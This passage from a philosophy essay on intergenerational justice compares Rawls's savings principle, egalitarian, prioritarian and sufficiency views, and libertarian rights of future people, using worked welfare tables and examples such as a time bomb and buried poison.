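| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving without end | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

If the parties used maximin, they would choose not to save. Picchio argues that they should not use it here, because Rawls reserved maximin for choices in which the other options risk an intolerable outcome, and saving carries no such risk when his principle requires little from the poor. Nor can they calculate an average, because they don't know how many generations there will be. Picchio proposes that they use maximax instead, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. Maximax ranks Rawls's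 two stages above no saving, but ranks endless saving above both. Picchio accepts this result and concludes that Rawls's own method requires continual economic growth, which Rawls had wanted to avoid.

Maximax seems a reckless rule for such a choice. It would also favour keeping every earlier generation at 1 so that the last could live very well. Picchio answers that the parties cannot imagine being the last generation, because Rawls thinks of society as cooperation that continues from generation to generation with no expected end. This excludes the example, but maximax still ranks options only by their best outcome, regardless of how many people are left worse off to achieve it.

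The parties do not need maximax to prefer two stages to no saving, since the first generation loses 1 unit, the second gains 1, and every later generation gains 3. The choice between two stages and endless saving is harder. Under endless saving, the third generation would have to give up a unit to make its successors richer than itself, when it and its successors could all have had 5.

### The missing savings rate

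Rawls never said how much each generation should save, and he doubted that anyone could define precise limits. He thought a theory could still exclude extremes, such as the saving rates that utilitarianism may require. This is reasonable, but a government setting its budget cannot use the principle to decide whether to invest 10% or 25% of national income.

The later version of the argument may imply a specific saving rate. If the parties assume that their predecessors have always saved at the rate they themselves choose, and they want as much consumption as possible, they will choose the rate that gives the highest sustainable consumption. This is the economist Edmund Phelps's "golden rule" of saving, which Picchio thinks probably influenced Rawls's revision. In the standard growth model, if 1% more capital raises output by 0.3%, the golden-rule rate is 30% of output, including the saving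 needed to replace worn-out capital and equip a growing population.

A savings rate of 30% is less than half of the two-thirds that Arrow found unacceptable, but it does not fit Rawls's aims. A society following it would keep building up capital until consumption could rise no further, even if just institutions were secure long before then. Rawls's two stages would follow only if the parties cared about just institutions for their own sake, or at least valued additional income very little once those institutions were secure.

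### Reciprocity across generations

Barry's objection to Rawls is more fundamental than a dispute over the savings rate. He argued that if justice is a matter of reciprocity, no revision can extend the theory to people who will never be able to give us anything.

Some recent work tries to answer this objection. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) reinterprets and develops Rawls's own theory for generations that do not overlap. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) argues that relations between generations can be analysed as a collective action problem without changing the standard original position. It combines indirect reciprocity, in which people repay their predecessors by giving to their successors, with people's interests in what happens after their deaths. Our successors cannot make us richer, but they can affect whether our projects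 continue and how we are remembered.

This gives living people something to hope for from later generations. But later people could honour a generation that left them very little or forget a generous one, and no agreement could bind them to do otherwise. Attas avoids the need for an actual exchange by redesigning the original position to represent generations as cooperating, even though they do not. Critics of reciprocity may wonder why an exchange that never takes place should create duties.

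The alternative is to give reciprocity a smaller role. Paden, in *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, argues that the parties would save because they have a sense of justice. Forster (2019), in *Rawlsian Justice*, relies on natural duties, which people have without any agreement, and argues that they are strongest towards those who are vulnerable to us. Rawls had already described the savings principle as an interpretation of the natural duty to uphold and further just institutions. On this view, the first generation has a duty to save even though nobody saved for it. The original position then only divides the work fairly between generations, so it has to supply the savings rate that Rawls left open.

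## Equality, priority and having enough

Rawls applied the difference principle only to people alive at the same time. A strict egalitarian sees no reason for that limit, because if it is bad that one person has a worse life than another, it should be just as bad when they live three centuries apart.

### How unequal a stream is

A strict egalitarian needs a measure of inequality to rank the four policies. The simplest is the gap between the best-off and the worst-off generation. By that measure, Hold comes first, followed by Gain, Spend and Save. Spend ranks above Save even though it leaves the third generation at 4, while no generation under Save falls below 7.

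Other measures compare the differences with average welfare. The coefficient of variation, for example, divides the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) by the mean.

| Policy | Mean | Gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 10.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gain | 11.33 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Spend | 8.67 | 10 | 4.11 | 0.47 |
| Save | 13.00 | 13 | 5.35 | 0.41 |

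Save is more equal than Spend by the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of welfare by its average. The gap between generations is larger in Save, but the average is higher by a greater proportion. To choose between the two measures, an egalitarian has to decide whether inequality grows when everyone's welfare doubles, since this doubles the gap but leaves the coefficient of variation the same.

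Economists mostly use relative measures for income, but income has a natural zero and welfare may not. If we moved the zero of the welfare scale so that every number in the four policies rose by 10, nobody's life would change, but Spend (0.22) would become slightly more equal than Save (0.23) on a relative measure. Anyone who uses such a measure has to say what zero welfare means. One candidate is a life that is only just not worth living.

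Neither measure depends on the direction of change, so a society that climbs from 4 to 8 to 14 is just as unequal as one that falls from 14 to 8 to 4. Neither depends on the level of welfare either, so the stream (1, 1, 1) is as equal as Hold, and someone who cared only about equality would have no reason to prefer Hold.

### Levelling down

If the first generation under Gain threw away its better strain of seed, Gain would turn into Hold and all the inequality would disappear. A strict egalitarian has to say that this would be an improvement in one respect, although it would take 1 unit from the second generation and 3 from the third and benefit nobody. This is the levelling-down objection, which Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that strict egalitarianism between generations implies that it is in one respect worse if our descendants are better off than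 we are.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. Meijers reports that most luck egalitarians hold this view. They object to people being worse off than others through no fault of their own. They think we have a reason to make generations equal, but other reasons can outweigh it.

For example, an egalitarian could score each stream by its total welfare minus k times the gap between its best-off and worst-off generations, where k is the weight given to equality. Save comes first if k is below 0.5, Gain if k is between 0.5 and 1.33, and Hold if k is higher. If k is below 1, levelling down always lowers the score, because taking one unit from a generation reduces the total by 1 and the gap by at most 1. So an egalitarian who sets k at 0.7 prefers Gain to Save, as critics of utilitarianism do, but would never throw away the seed.

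The critic may still find it odd that Hold is better than Gain in *any* respect, since nobody is better off in it. This complaint seems to rest on the assumption that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone, which is hard to accept when applied to future people. Because of the non-identity problem, a policy that ruins the planet may be worse for no one, yet few critics of equality would conclude that ruining the planet is not worse. As Meijers notes, the non-identity problem does not affect egalitarians who treat equality as an impersonal value, one that can make the world better without making it better for anybody. The levelling-down objection is therefore weaker between distant generations than between neighbours. But this shows only that there may be some impersonal values, not that equality is one of them.

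### People who never coexist

A more basic doubt is whether inequality matters at all between people whose lives never overlap. Finneron-Burns, in *Luck egalitarianism and non-overlapping generations*, points out that many of the reasons for disliking inequality depend on people living together. Inequality lets the rich dominate the poor, distorts politics and damages the self-respect of those at the bottom. But people who died in 1800 cannot feel humiliated by how much better off we are. The living do have great power over their successors, but only because they come first, and they would have just as much if every generation were equally well off.

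Shlomi Segall holds instead that an arbitrary disadvantage is unfair and bad in itself. Arneson likewise thinks that if we care about equality, we should care about it "among people everywhere at all times". This part of the dispute is hard to take much further because one side relies on an intuition that the other does not share.

Finneron-Burns also doubts that generations can have bad luck in the relevant sense. A person's bad luck usually means that things could have gone better for them. If our policies also determine who will exist, the people we leave badly off could not have lived in a better-off generation. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen avoids this problem by counting as bad luck any disadvantage a person is not responsible for. But his examples, such as a low level of technology, are bad in absolute terms. As Finneron-Burns observes, they do not explain what is wrong with living very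 well but slightly less well than one's predecessors.

On Lippert-Rasmussen's version of luck egalitarianism, an inequality is unjust only if someone is worse off because of bad luck. Spend is therefore unjust, because the first generation's choice leaves the third worse off, but Save is not, because the first generation is worse off by its own choice. Gain is also acceptable, but the theory gives the first generation no duty to prefer it to Hold. Finneron-Burns imagines people living badly in an overheated world who discover a way to restore the climate for everyone after them without making themselves worse off. Most of us would think they ought to use it, but if they don't, later people will live just as badly as they do, so there will be no inequality to object to.

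Natural events cause a different problem. Suppose a change in the weather greatly improves harvests during the lifetime of one later generation. That is good luck for them and bad luck for us, since it could have come in our time. Lucky farmers could share grain with unlucky contemporaries, but not with the dead. Segall therefore holds that such an inequality is unjust, but denies that anyone should do something about it. This works for inequalities between us and past people, whom we cannot help, but less well for those between us and future people, because we could restore equality in advance by using up resources they would otherwise have had.

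G. A. Cohen held that equality can be unjust if it results from bad luck. Suppose one generation works hard to give the next a better life, but a natural disaster wipes out the whole advantage. The two generations end up equal, but on Cohen's view this is unjust, though less so than if the disaster had left the second generation worse off than the first.

Gosseries (2019) argues in *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?* that such inequalities can be pro tanto unjust, meaning in one respect but perhaps not overall. They can be unjust whether the dead passed on more or less than they inherited, and this does not imply that they or we acted unjustly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2023 book compares generations to help determine what we owe future people, but does not require equality between generations that never overlap for its own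 sake. The encyclopedia lists Simon Caney's 2025 essay on global intergenerational justice among the accounts that give inequality between such generations moral significance.

This supporting role seems about right. A large gap between two generations may be evidence that one has wasted or hoarded something. But the worst thing about Spend is that the third generation lives at 4, and it would be no better off if the first generation had lived at 4 too.

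### Gosseries's case against saving

Gosseries argues that once a society's just institutions are secure, each generation must hand on neither less nor more than it inherited. Most people accept the ban on handing on less. The ban on handing on more sounds absurd, because it is hard to see whom parents wrong when they go without for their children's sake. Gosseries answers that they wrong the poorest members of their own generation, who could have had the surplus instead.

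The argument depends on inequality within each generation, which welfare streams leave out. Suppose that half of every generation lives at 6 and the other half at 14, and that each generation has a surplus large enough to raise its own poor to 8. If every generation spends its surplus on its own poor, nobody in any generation lives below 8. If the first generation instead passes its surplus on, the second may be able to raise its poor to 10, but the first generation's poor stay at 6 even if the surplus triples in value, because none of it can come back to them.

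This is leximin applied to individuals rather than to whole generations. It does not favour the living, because the same rule protects the poor of every generation. Gosseries (2005) assumes a constant population in *The Egalitarian Case Against Brundtland's Sustainability* but notes that egalitarian rules naturally apply per head. If the next generation is a fifth smaller, its predecessors may leave it a fifth less capital in total.

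Gosseries makes an exception for natural disasters that people can predict. Luck egalitarians think that people should bear the consequences of their own choices but that everyone should share the burden of misfortunes nobody chose. If we knew that an earthquake would harm the next generation but not us, we would therefore have a duty to save for them. Suppose both generations would otherwise have 10 units each, the next one will lose 4 in the earthquake, and each unit we give up provides them with one unit. We should then give up 2, leaving both generations with 8. A theory based on indirect reciprocity could not require this, since under such a theory people never have to hand on more than they received.

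The case against saving depends on whatever we do not save reaching the poor, and often it won't. A government that cancels a research programme may use the money to cut taxes for the rich, which leaves later generations worse off without helping the poor. Gosseries can reply that justice also requires the government to redistribute the money. On his theory it does, but that requirement gives us little reason to stop saving in a society that will not redistribute.

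Leximin does not support the ban in every case either. In Gain, the first generation gives up nothing by passing on the better seed, so its poor lose nothing and leximin ranks Gain above Hold. A strict rule of neither less nor more would forbid Gain. Gosseries now seems to allow for such cases. In *Axel Gosseries*, a review of Gosseries's 2023 book, Weinbrenner (2024) explains that Gosseries calls the leximin account the "narrow path" because it leaves very little room for saving or dissaving, and that he supports a less strict version of it.

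Weinbrenner also describes his worry about letting inheritance determine what we owe. If our predecessors wasted half of what they had, a duty to pass on what we received covers only the remaining half, and their waste lowers the standard for everyone after them. Gosseries suggests the narrow path could apply "from now on". Our starting point would still be arbitrary, but the rule would no longer depend on treating it as a fair share.

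### The priority view

The priority view shares the egalitarian's concern for the badly off but does not compare people with one another. A benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. Parfit compared this to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe but would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them.

To apply the view to a stream, we transform each generation's welfare, w, by a function g(w) and add up the results. The function must always rise with welfare, so that every benefit counts, but at a decreasing rate, so that benefits to the worse off count for more. Examples are the square root of w and −1/w.

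| Policy | Sum of w | Sum of √w | Sum of −1/w |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 30 | 9.49 | −0.300 |
| Gain | 34 | 10.08 | −0.268 |
| Save | 39 | 10.58 | −0.276 |
| Spend | 26 | 8.57 | −0.446 |

Save still comes first with the square root, as it does for a utilitarian, but Gain ranks above it with −1/w, which gives much more priority to the worse off. An extra unit for someone at 4 counts twice as much as one for someone at 16 under the square root, and sixteen times as much under −1/w.

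Both functions give an extra unit of welfare a weight proportional to w^−γ, where a higher γ (gamma) gives more priority to the worse off. When γ is 0, every unit counts equally, as in utilitarianism. The square root corresponds to a γ of 0.5 and −1/w to a γ of 2. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. Gain overtakes Save when γ reaches about 1.6, and Hold overtakes Save when γ is slightly above 3. Hold never overtakes Gain, because nobody is better off under Hold. The priority view therefore avoids the levelling-down objection.

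The priority view also allows the trade-offs that maximin rules out. Maximin ranks (9.99, 100, 100) below Hold, but the priority view does so only if γ is about 1,100 or higher.

γ is not the same as η, which concerns how much welfare people get from extra consumption. γ describes how much a unit of welfare matters once we know who gets it, so someone can accept a high η and still hold, with the utilitarians, that γ is 0. In practice the two are easy to confuse, because an economist who chooses a high η out of concern about inequality may be including both.

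Like the coefficient of variation, the priority view can rank outcomes differently depending on where we set the zero of the welfare scale. If we again add 10 to every number, −1/w puts Save ahead of Gain, at −0.138 against −0.141. The utilitarian ranking stays the same as long as the number of people is fixed, because adding 10 to everyone's welfare adds the same amount to every total.

### How much the priority view demands

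The main objection to the priority view between generations is that it requires the living to sacrifice too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that small benefits to a very large number of future people may add up to a reason for heavy sacrifice now, just as they do under utilitarianism. Suppose again that each unit the first generation gives up brings every later generation 0.05 units, but now the units measure welfare and everyone starts at 10. The table shows how many of its 10 units the first generation should give up.

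| γ | With 100 later generations | With 1,000 later generations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Raising γ helps, but however high we set it, the first generation must give up nearly everything if the future is long enough. Leximin requires no sacrifice from that generation in this case, no matter how many generations follow. Gosseries argues that nearly any departure from a strict concern for equality or for the worst off allows large sacrifices by the present generation, because the future is so populous and gains in productivity mostly benefit later people. His narrow path has many odd consequences, but the risk of such sacrifices is a good reason to take it seriously.

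The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the priority view will be less demanding if all future people will be better off than we are anyway. That depends on γ. If the later generations in our example lived at 20 instead of 10, the view would require nothing from the first generation with a γ of 10, even with 1,000 successors. But with a γ of 2, it would still require the first generation to give up 7.1 of its 10 units to enrich people who are already twice as well off. A supporter of the priority view could borrow Arrow's permission to favour oneself, but that permission would have the same weakness when the future is very long.

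### Having enough

On the sufficiency view, once everyone has enough, justice requires much less of us, or nothing more. The best-known version comes from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. It defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Gosseries thinks "needs" is most plausibly read as basic needs.

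The definition gives no rule for resolving conflicts between present and future needs. Gosseries contrasts it with a rule proposed by the ecological economist Herman Daly, which puts the basic needs of the present first, the basic needs of the future second and the luxuries of the present last. Under Daly's rule, people today may not burn oil for amusement if future people will need it to meet their basic needs. But the rule also puts one hungry person today ahead of any number of hungry people later, and Sidgwick would have questioned giving people priority because they live earlier.

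Suppose a welfare level of 8 is enough. Everyone then has enough under Hold and Gain, but the first generation falls 1 unit short under Save, and the third falls 4 units short under Spend. Save and Spend are equally bad if we count only the generations that fall short, but Save is better if we add up the shortfalls.

Suppose a person needs 8 units of welfare to have enough. Maximizing the number of people who have enough would then mean raising one person from 7.9 to 8 rather than another from 1 to 7, because only the first would reach 8. Minimizing the total shortfall avoids this ugly result but has a milder fault. It would mean raising ten people from 7 to 7.6 rather than one person from 1 to 6, because the ten gain 6 units between them and the one gains only 5.

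The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a third option, applying the priority view below the threshold. For instance, we could square each shortfall before adding them up. Helping the ten people then reduces the total by 8.4, while helping the one person reduces it by 45. Enough slight gains to people just below the line could still outweigh a large gain to someone at the bottom, but it would take more than fifty people instead of ten.

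Supporters of sufficiency also disagree about how much priority to give people who lack enough. If the priority is absolute, no gain above the threshold can make up for any loss below it, so (8, 8, 8) is better than (7.99, 100, 100). Maximin has the same problem, though here it arises only when someone is below the threshold. Risk makes absolute priority even harder to accept. Some distant generation will always have a chance of falling below 8, and the living would have to give up everything they have above 8 if doing so reduced that chance even slightly.

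Weaker versions give extra weight to benefits below the threshold but allow other benefits to outweigh them. Suppose that each unit below 8 counts k times as much as a unit above it. Under Save, the first generation has one unit less below the line and two less above it than under Gain, while the other generations together have eight more above it. Gain is therefore better if k is more than 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the weaker version more plausible between generations, and the absolute version seems hard to defend when risk is involved.

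Even absolute sufficiency protects the living better than the priority view does in one respect, because it never requires people to drop below the threshold merely to benefit others who already have enough.

### Where to draw the line

Arneson and others object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to believe that a benefit matters much less once a person's welfare rises from 7.99 to 8.01. The choice of threshold also has large effects, as the next table shows for the four policies.

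| Threshold | Generations below it: Hold, Gain, Save, Spend | Total shortfall: Hold, Gain, Save, Spend |
|---:|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 4 |
| 12 | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 6, 3, 5, 12 |
| 20 | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 30, 26, 21, 34 |

At a threshold of 7, Save is as good as Hold and Gain. At 8, it is worse than both. At 12, it is the best of the four if we count the people who fall short, but Gain is better if we add up their shortfalls. At 20, nobody has more than enough, so minimizing the total shortfall is the same as maximizing total welfare, and this form of the sufficiency view ranks the options as utilitarianism does.

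Defenders usually reply that some thresholds correspond to real changes in people's lives. Someone without food becomes apathetic and weak, suffers organ damage and eventually dies, whatever their nationality, religion or century. A threshold based on such needs is not arbitrary. Rawls also has a reason for his threshold, which is set at the conditions that just institutions need. Some egalitarians say people have enough when they can live as equals among their contemporaries, so the threshold rises as a society grows richer.

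These replies show that there can be a reason for a threshold, but they don't make the threshold sharp. Hunger and the insecurity of a parliament both get worse by degrees. A supporter of the weaker version can accept this and reduce the extra weight gradually over a range instead of removing it all at one point. But the more gradual the change, the closer the theory comes to the priority view.

The other common objection is that the sufficiency view permits decline. If 8 is enough, a generation living at 14 may leave its successors 11, and they may leave theirs 8, even if all three could have lived at 14. Gosseries regards this as one of two injustices that the Brundtland definition allows. The other is saving money for the future when it could have gone to the worst off among the living, which the definition allows if the worst off already have enough. He also points out that, under the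 sufficiency view, a person born with a finger missing would have no claim to compensation if she could still meet her basic needs.

How serious the objection is depends on a distinction Meijers takes from the philosopher Paula Casal. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to have enough. The negative thesis is that inequalities among people who have enough don't matter for justice. Only someone who accepts the negative thesis has to be indifferent between (14, 11, 8) and (14, 14, 14), or between Hold and Gain. Someone who accepts only the positive thesis can also give some weight to benefits above the line, and so object to the decline.

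Other replies add duties that do not depend on the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we may owe respect to valuable things our predecessors left us, and so should not wilfully destroy them even if our successors would have enough without them. Casal's own 2024 proposal, "Conservationist Sufficiency", instead uses the threshold to limit when damage to nature is justified. Meeting everyone's basic needs can justify some damage, but once those needs are met, the wish for further human benefits cannot justify more. A rich generation that already has enough therefore could not justify cutting down the forest by pointing to the further benefits.

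This answer is attractive for forests and the climate, but it would allow a generation to let its hospitals and universities decay to the minimum. To object, a supporter of sufficiency has to give welfare above the threshold some weight and say how much, as supporters of the priority view do when they set a value for γ.

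## Libertarian rights and people who do not yet exist

Libertarians ask whether anyone violated another person's rights in bringing about a stream of welfare. They do not rank the streams themselves, so they don't have to decide how much weight to give welfare at different levels.

Libertarian rights begin with full self-ownership. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) say that people own themselves as completely as a slave-owner claims to own a slave. A full self-owner controls the use of her body and may transfer that control to others. She may use force to defend her body, can claim compensation if someone uses it without permission, and cannot lose these rights without her consent. If she also owns the materials she works with, she owns what she makes.

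Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treated such rights as side-constraints, in contrast to a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize the number of violations. Suppose a mob will burn down a neighbourhood unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. Someone who wants to minimize violations would punish him, but a side-constraint forbids it. It also forbids punishing him to prevent a hundred wrongful punishments in the next century.

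Nozick's reason is that people live separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist suffers now and benefits later, but a person who gives things up for posterity does not get "some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". The number of future people therefore does not affect what the living owe. If 1,000 generations were to follow, utilitarianism could require the first generation to give up nearly everything, whereas a libertarian would say that nobody may force it to give up anything. Equally, if people in 2200 have rights, no benefit to people today, even billions of them, could justify killing someone in 2200.

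Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Such an exception could matter a great deal over a long future, since it might allow governments to tax people for many of the projects longtermists favour.

### What the four policies leave out

The same welfare levels can come about in different ways, as in the story of the forest. The table lists verdicts on some of these ways.

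| Policy | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Save | The first generation gave up 3 units freely | Just |
| Save | A government took the 3 units in tax | Unjust |
| Gain | The finder of the better seed gave it away | Just |
| Gain | A government seized the seed from its finder | Unjust |
| Spend | The first generation consumed only what it had produced | Just |
| Spend | The first generation left a poison that later injured people | Unjust, if later people have rights |

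Save would be just in the first case and unjust in the second whether its total were 39 or 390. Gain, which most of the other principles rank well, can be unjust, and Spend can be just even though the third generation lives at 4. (The verdict on the felled forest depends on the Lockean proviso.)

A just act may still be wrong. Steiner and Vallentyne allow that some duties may be owed to no one in particular, and a generation that squanders its wealth might breach such a duty. But libertarians generally think that a government may use force only to protect rights. Nozick argued that no state with broader powers can be just (Vallentyne 2011, *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*).

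This has the harsh consequence that if astronomers discovered an asteroid that would strike in 2200, a government would not be allowed to tax people to deflect it. Letting it strike would violate nobody's rights, because nobody launched it. Mazor and Vallentyne (2018), in *Libertarianism, Left and Right*, discuss a similar case in which a child is drowning in a puddle and nobody may force the only passer-by to help. They report Nozick's reply that a principle allowing such force might also let the state take an eye from people who have two and give it to the blind. This is a good reason to protect people's bodies but a weak objection to a small tax.

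### Who can hold a right

Most libertarians accept the choice theory of rights. *Left-Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (Steiner, 2009) defines this as the theory that a person has a right only if she has the power to enforce the duty it places on others or to release them from it. Someone who is owed £10, for example, can demand the money or cancel the debt. Young children, the dead and the unborn can do neither, so on this theory they have no rights.

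The interest theory holds that rights protect interests, so people who will definitely exist can already have rights, because what we do now can affect their interests. Libertarians have difficulty accepting this theory because it may permit others to force an adult to stop smoking for her own good. Steiner and Vallentyne knew of no libertarian who had accepted the theory.

Vallentyne therefore proposed a hybrid, which he calls the choice-prioritizing theory. An act violates a person's right if she has validly refused it, or if she has not validly consented and the act is against her interests. Forcing help on a smoker who refuses it violates her rights, but pushing someone out of the way of a truck she hasn't seen does not, because she has not refused and the push is good for her.

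| Theory | Do young children have rights? | Do future people have rights? | May others force an adult to stop smoking for her own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | No | No, as usually understood | No |
| Interest | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Hybrid | Yes | Yes | No |

The hybrid suits a libertarian who cares about posterity, but it gives future people less protection than living adults. A landowner today can refuse to let a dam flood her fields even if the dam would make her richer. People born after its construction never had the chance to refuse, so building it violates none of their rights as long as it is not against their interests. (If the dam also affects who is born, the non-identity problem makes it hard to say what would be against their interests.)

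### A bomb for someone not yet born

Steiner and Vallentyne test libertarian theories with the case of a time bomb, set today, that is certain to kill someone who will come into existence tomorrow, already an adult. The philosopher Richard De George argued that future people cannot now have anything, including rights. Griffith calls this the "nonexistence" argument in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*. The argument seems to imply that setting the bomb violates nobody's rights.

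The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the victim does not need to have rights today, because she will have a right not to be killed when the bomb explodes, and an act done today can violate that right. This seems correct. Someone who posts a letter bomb on Monday violates the rights of the person who opens it on Thursday, and whether that person existed on Monday does not seem to matter. Steiner and Vallentyne call the reply at least arguable, but do not settle the question.

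In a similar case from Nozick's book, a couple plan to have a child and kill it at age three, arguing that a short life is better for the child than none. Nozick answers that once the child exists it has claims, even against parents who created it in order to violate those claims. This supports the reply about the bomb, though a strict choice theorist would have to deny that a three-year-old has any rights.

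A choice theorist can accept the reply if a right-holder only needs to be capable of choosing, because the bomb's victim is an adult when it explodes. But if the victim needs power over the bomber's duty, as she does on Steiner's definition, it matters whether her life overlaps with the bomber's.

Even a strict choice theorist can say that the living will have duties to many people who are not yet born, though only once those people grow up. Suppose a man of 30 buries a leaking drum of poison, and a girl is born nearby five years later. When she turns 18, he is 53, and she can insist that he dig up the drum or let him leave it there.

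Now suppose the drum will not leak for 150 years, so nobody it injures will have lived at the same time as the man who buried it. A chain of overlapping generations does not obviously solve this problem, because the girl did not bury the drum, and libertarians recognize no general enforceable duty to protect strangers from someone else's hazard. The strict theory therefore implies that a bomb with a 30-year fuse violates its victim's rights but one with a 150-year fuse does not, which is a good reason to reject the theory.

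### Pollution that outlasts the polluter

Many people leave pollution behind for later generations. The US National Academies' *Different Ways of Thinking about Value* explains that libertarians regard pollution as a form of assault, trespass or invasion, and so approve of laws that limit it. They do not approve of laws that stop a landowner from destroying an endangered plant on her own land. Later generations might miss the plant, but its owner has not invaded anyone's body or property.

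Some writers apply the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. An article on the website E-International Relations sets out the argument that excessive emissions violate the rights of those they harm, that only consent could justify this, and that future generations cannot consent. Torpman (2016), in *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, concludes that libertarianism recommends cutting emissions and extracting less fossil fuel, and permits quite substantial government action.

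Other libertarians reject most policies made in the name of future generations. Brätland (2007), in *Rawlsian Investment Rules for “Intergenerational Equity”*, attacks Hartwick's rule, under which a society invests its income from exhaustible resources. Brätland argues that only individuals can act, save or own things, so it makes no sense to tell a generation to invest. Brätland also argues that governments have no just claim to the oil under their territory or its royalties, that taxing people to fund public investment is theft, and that private companies already look for new deposits as their old ones run down.

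Individuals act, not generations, but thousands of their separate acts can together poison a river. Brätland accepts that property rights include protection from damage by others, which victims can enforce by suing. He and Torpman therefore disagree less about whether pollution can violate rights than about what governments may do to prevent it.

Lawsuits work poorly against delayed harm. Nozick pointed out that even living people will not sue a polluter who costs each of them 20 cents, however large the total. He suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public and keep some of the unclaimed money. But people who are not yet born cannot hire a lawyer, and by the time they can, the polluter may be dead or bankrupt.

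Brätland also relies on private owners to look after resources for the future. Nozick similarly argued that if later people will pay to visit unspoiled forests, someone will profit from conserving them. This incentive works well over a few decades, since an owner can sell the forest to a younger buyer, but it almost disappears over centuries. If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, £1 million of ticket sales 200 years from now adds only about £58 to the forest's value today.

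### Paying the victims in advance

If the living cannot ask future people for consent, perhaps they can compensate them. A company that leaves a poison in the ground could also leave a fund to pay the people the poison harms. At a return of 2% a year, about £19,000 invested today would grow to £1 million in 200 years.

Nozick considered why we do not allow people to violate any right as long as they compensate the victim. One reason is fear. A person who learns that someone may break her arm next month and pay her $2,000 will probably spend the month afraid, even if the money would fully make up for the injury. Another reason is that the violator would keep all the net gain. Suppose a factory gains £10 million from a process that costs a landowner £1 million. If it needed her permission, she could bargain for a price between £1 million and £10 million. If it only has to compensate her for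 the damage, it keeps £9 million.

He nevertheless thought that some acts might be permissible with compensation when consent is impossible or very costly to obtain. Future victims seem to fit this description, though they too may live in fear of a leak, and they cannot negotiate the compensation. Vallentyne's hybrid theory might also permit the poison if the fund ensures that the whole arrangement is not against anyone's interests. If only consent can justify a violation, however, the poison is impermissible regardless of the fund's size.

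Even on the more permissive views, the money has to reach the people who are harmed. Leaving the world richer on average is not enough, because one person's wealth does not compensate another for an illness. Every generation in between would also have to leave the fund alone. Money cannot compensate the dead, although Nozick suggested that people at risk could benefit while alive by selling the right to any compensation payable on their death. People in 2200 could do this only if they knew about the poison.

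### If every risk violates a right

The drum might never leak, so a theory of rights needs to cover risk as well as harm. Mazor and Vallentyne explain that full self-ownership protects people against even tiny risks to their bodies. Someone who jogs because he is late for an appointment has a small chance of hitting a passer-by with his hand, so he would need the passers-by's consent to jog. Even walking carefully to the shops creates some risk, so full self-ownership would forbid nearly everything.

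A long future makes the problem worse. If an act has a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing each of ten billion future people, and these chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of killing at least one of them.

Mazor and Vallentyne suggest that libertarians retreat to *near-full* self-ownership, which permits trivial risks, but they acknowledge that this requires an account of which risks are trivial. Nozick saw that such an account is difficult to give because, in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates a right, which leaves no minimum level of harm from which to work out an acceptable risk. Future people also raise the question of whether to judge an act by the risk to each person or by the chance that someone will die. The act in the example is surely trivial by the first measure but not by the second. The risks to each person also add up, since a million such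 acts would give everyone a one in 10,000 chance of being killed.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested another reply, that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks. Each driver, for example, endangers others and accepts the same danger from them. Nozick objected that children who die in accidents never get to impose such risks in return. People in 2200 are in the same position, because they cannot endanger us in return for the risks we impose on them.

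Nozick's test for pollution looks more promising. It says a society should permit a polluting activity only if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it harms, and that they should then pay. If we extend this test to risk, people could jog and drive as long as they compensated anyone they injured, and a company could leave a lasting hazard only if it also provided for the victims. The test weighs benefits against harms, as a utilitarian would, but also requires compensation for the victims. It works least well for deaths, since no payment can make up for them. Libertarians who adopt it still have to decide what chance of killing someone in 2200 is acceptable.

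## How much libertarian principles require to be left

Self-ownership gives people rights over their own bodies, but it doesn't settle who may cut down a forest that nobody planted. Libertarians disagree about this, and their answers determine how much the living must leave for later generations.

Most libertarian principles about how much must be left for others begin with Locke. Varden (2010) explains in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge* that Locke wanted to reconcile his belief that the earth originally belongs to everyone in common with his belief that one person can come to own part of it without asking everyone else. His solution was that people own their labour, and so come to own whatever they mix it with, provided there is "enough, and as good left in common for others".

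### Versions of the proviso

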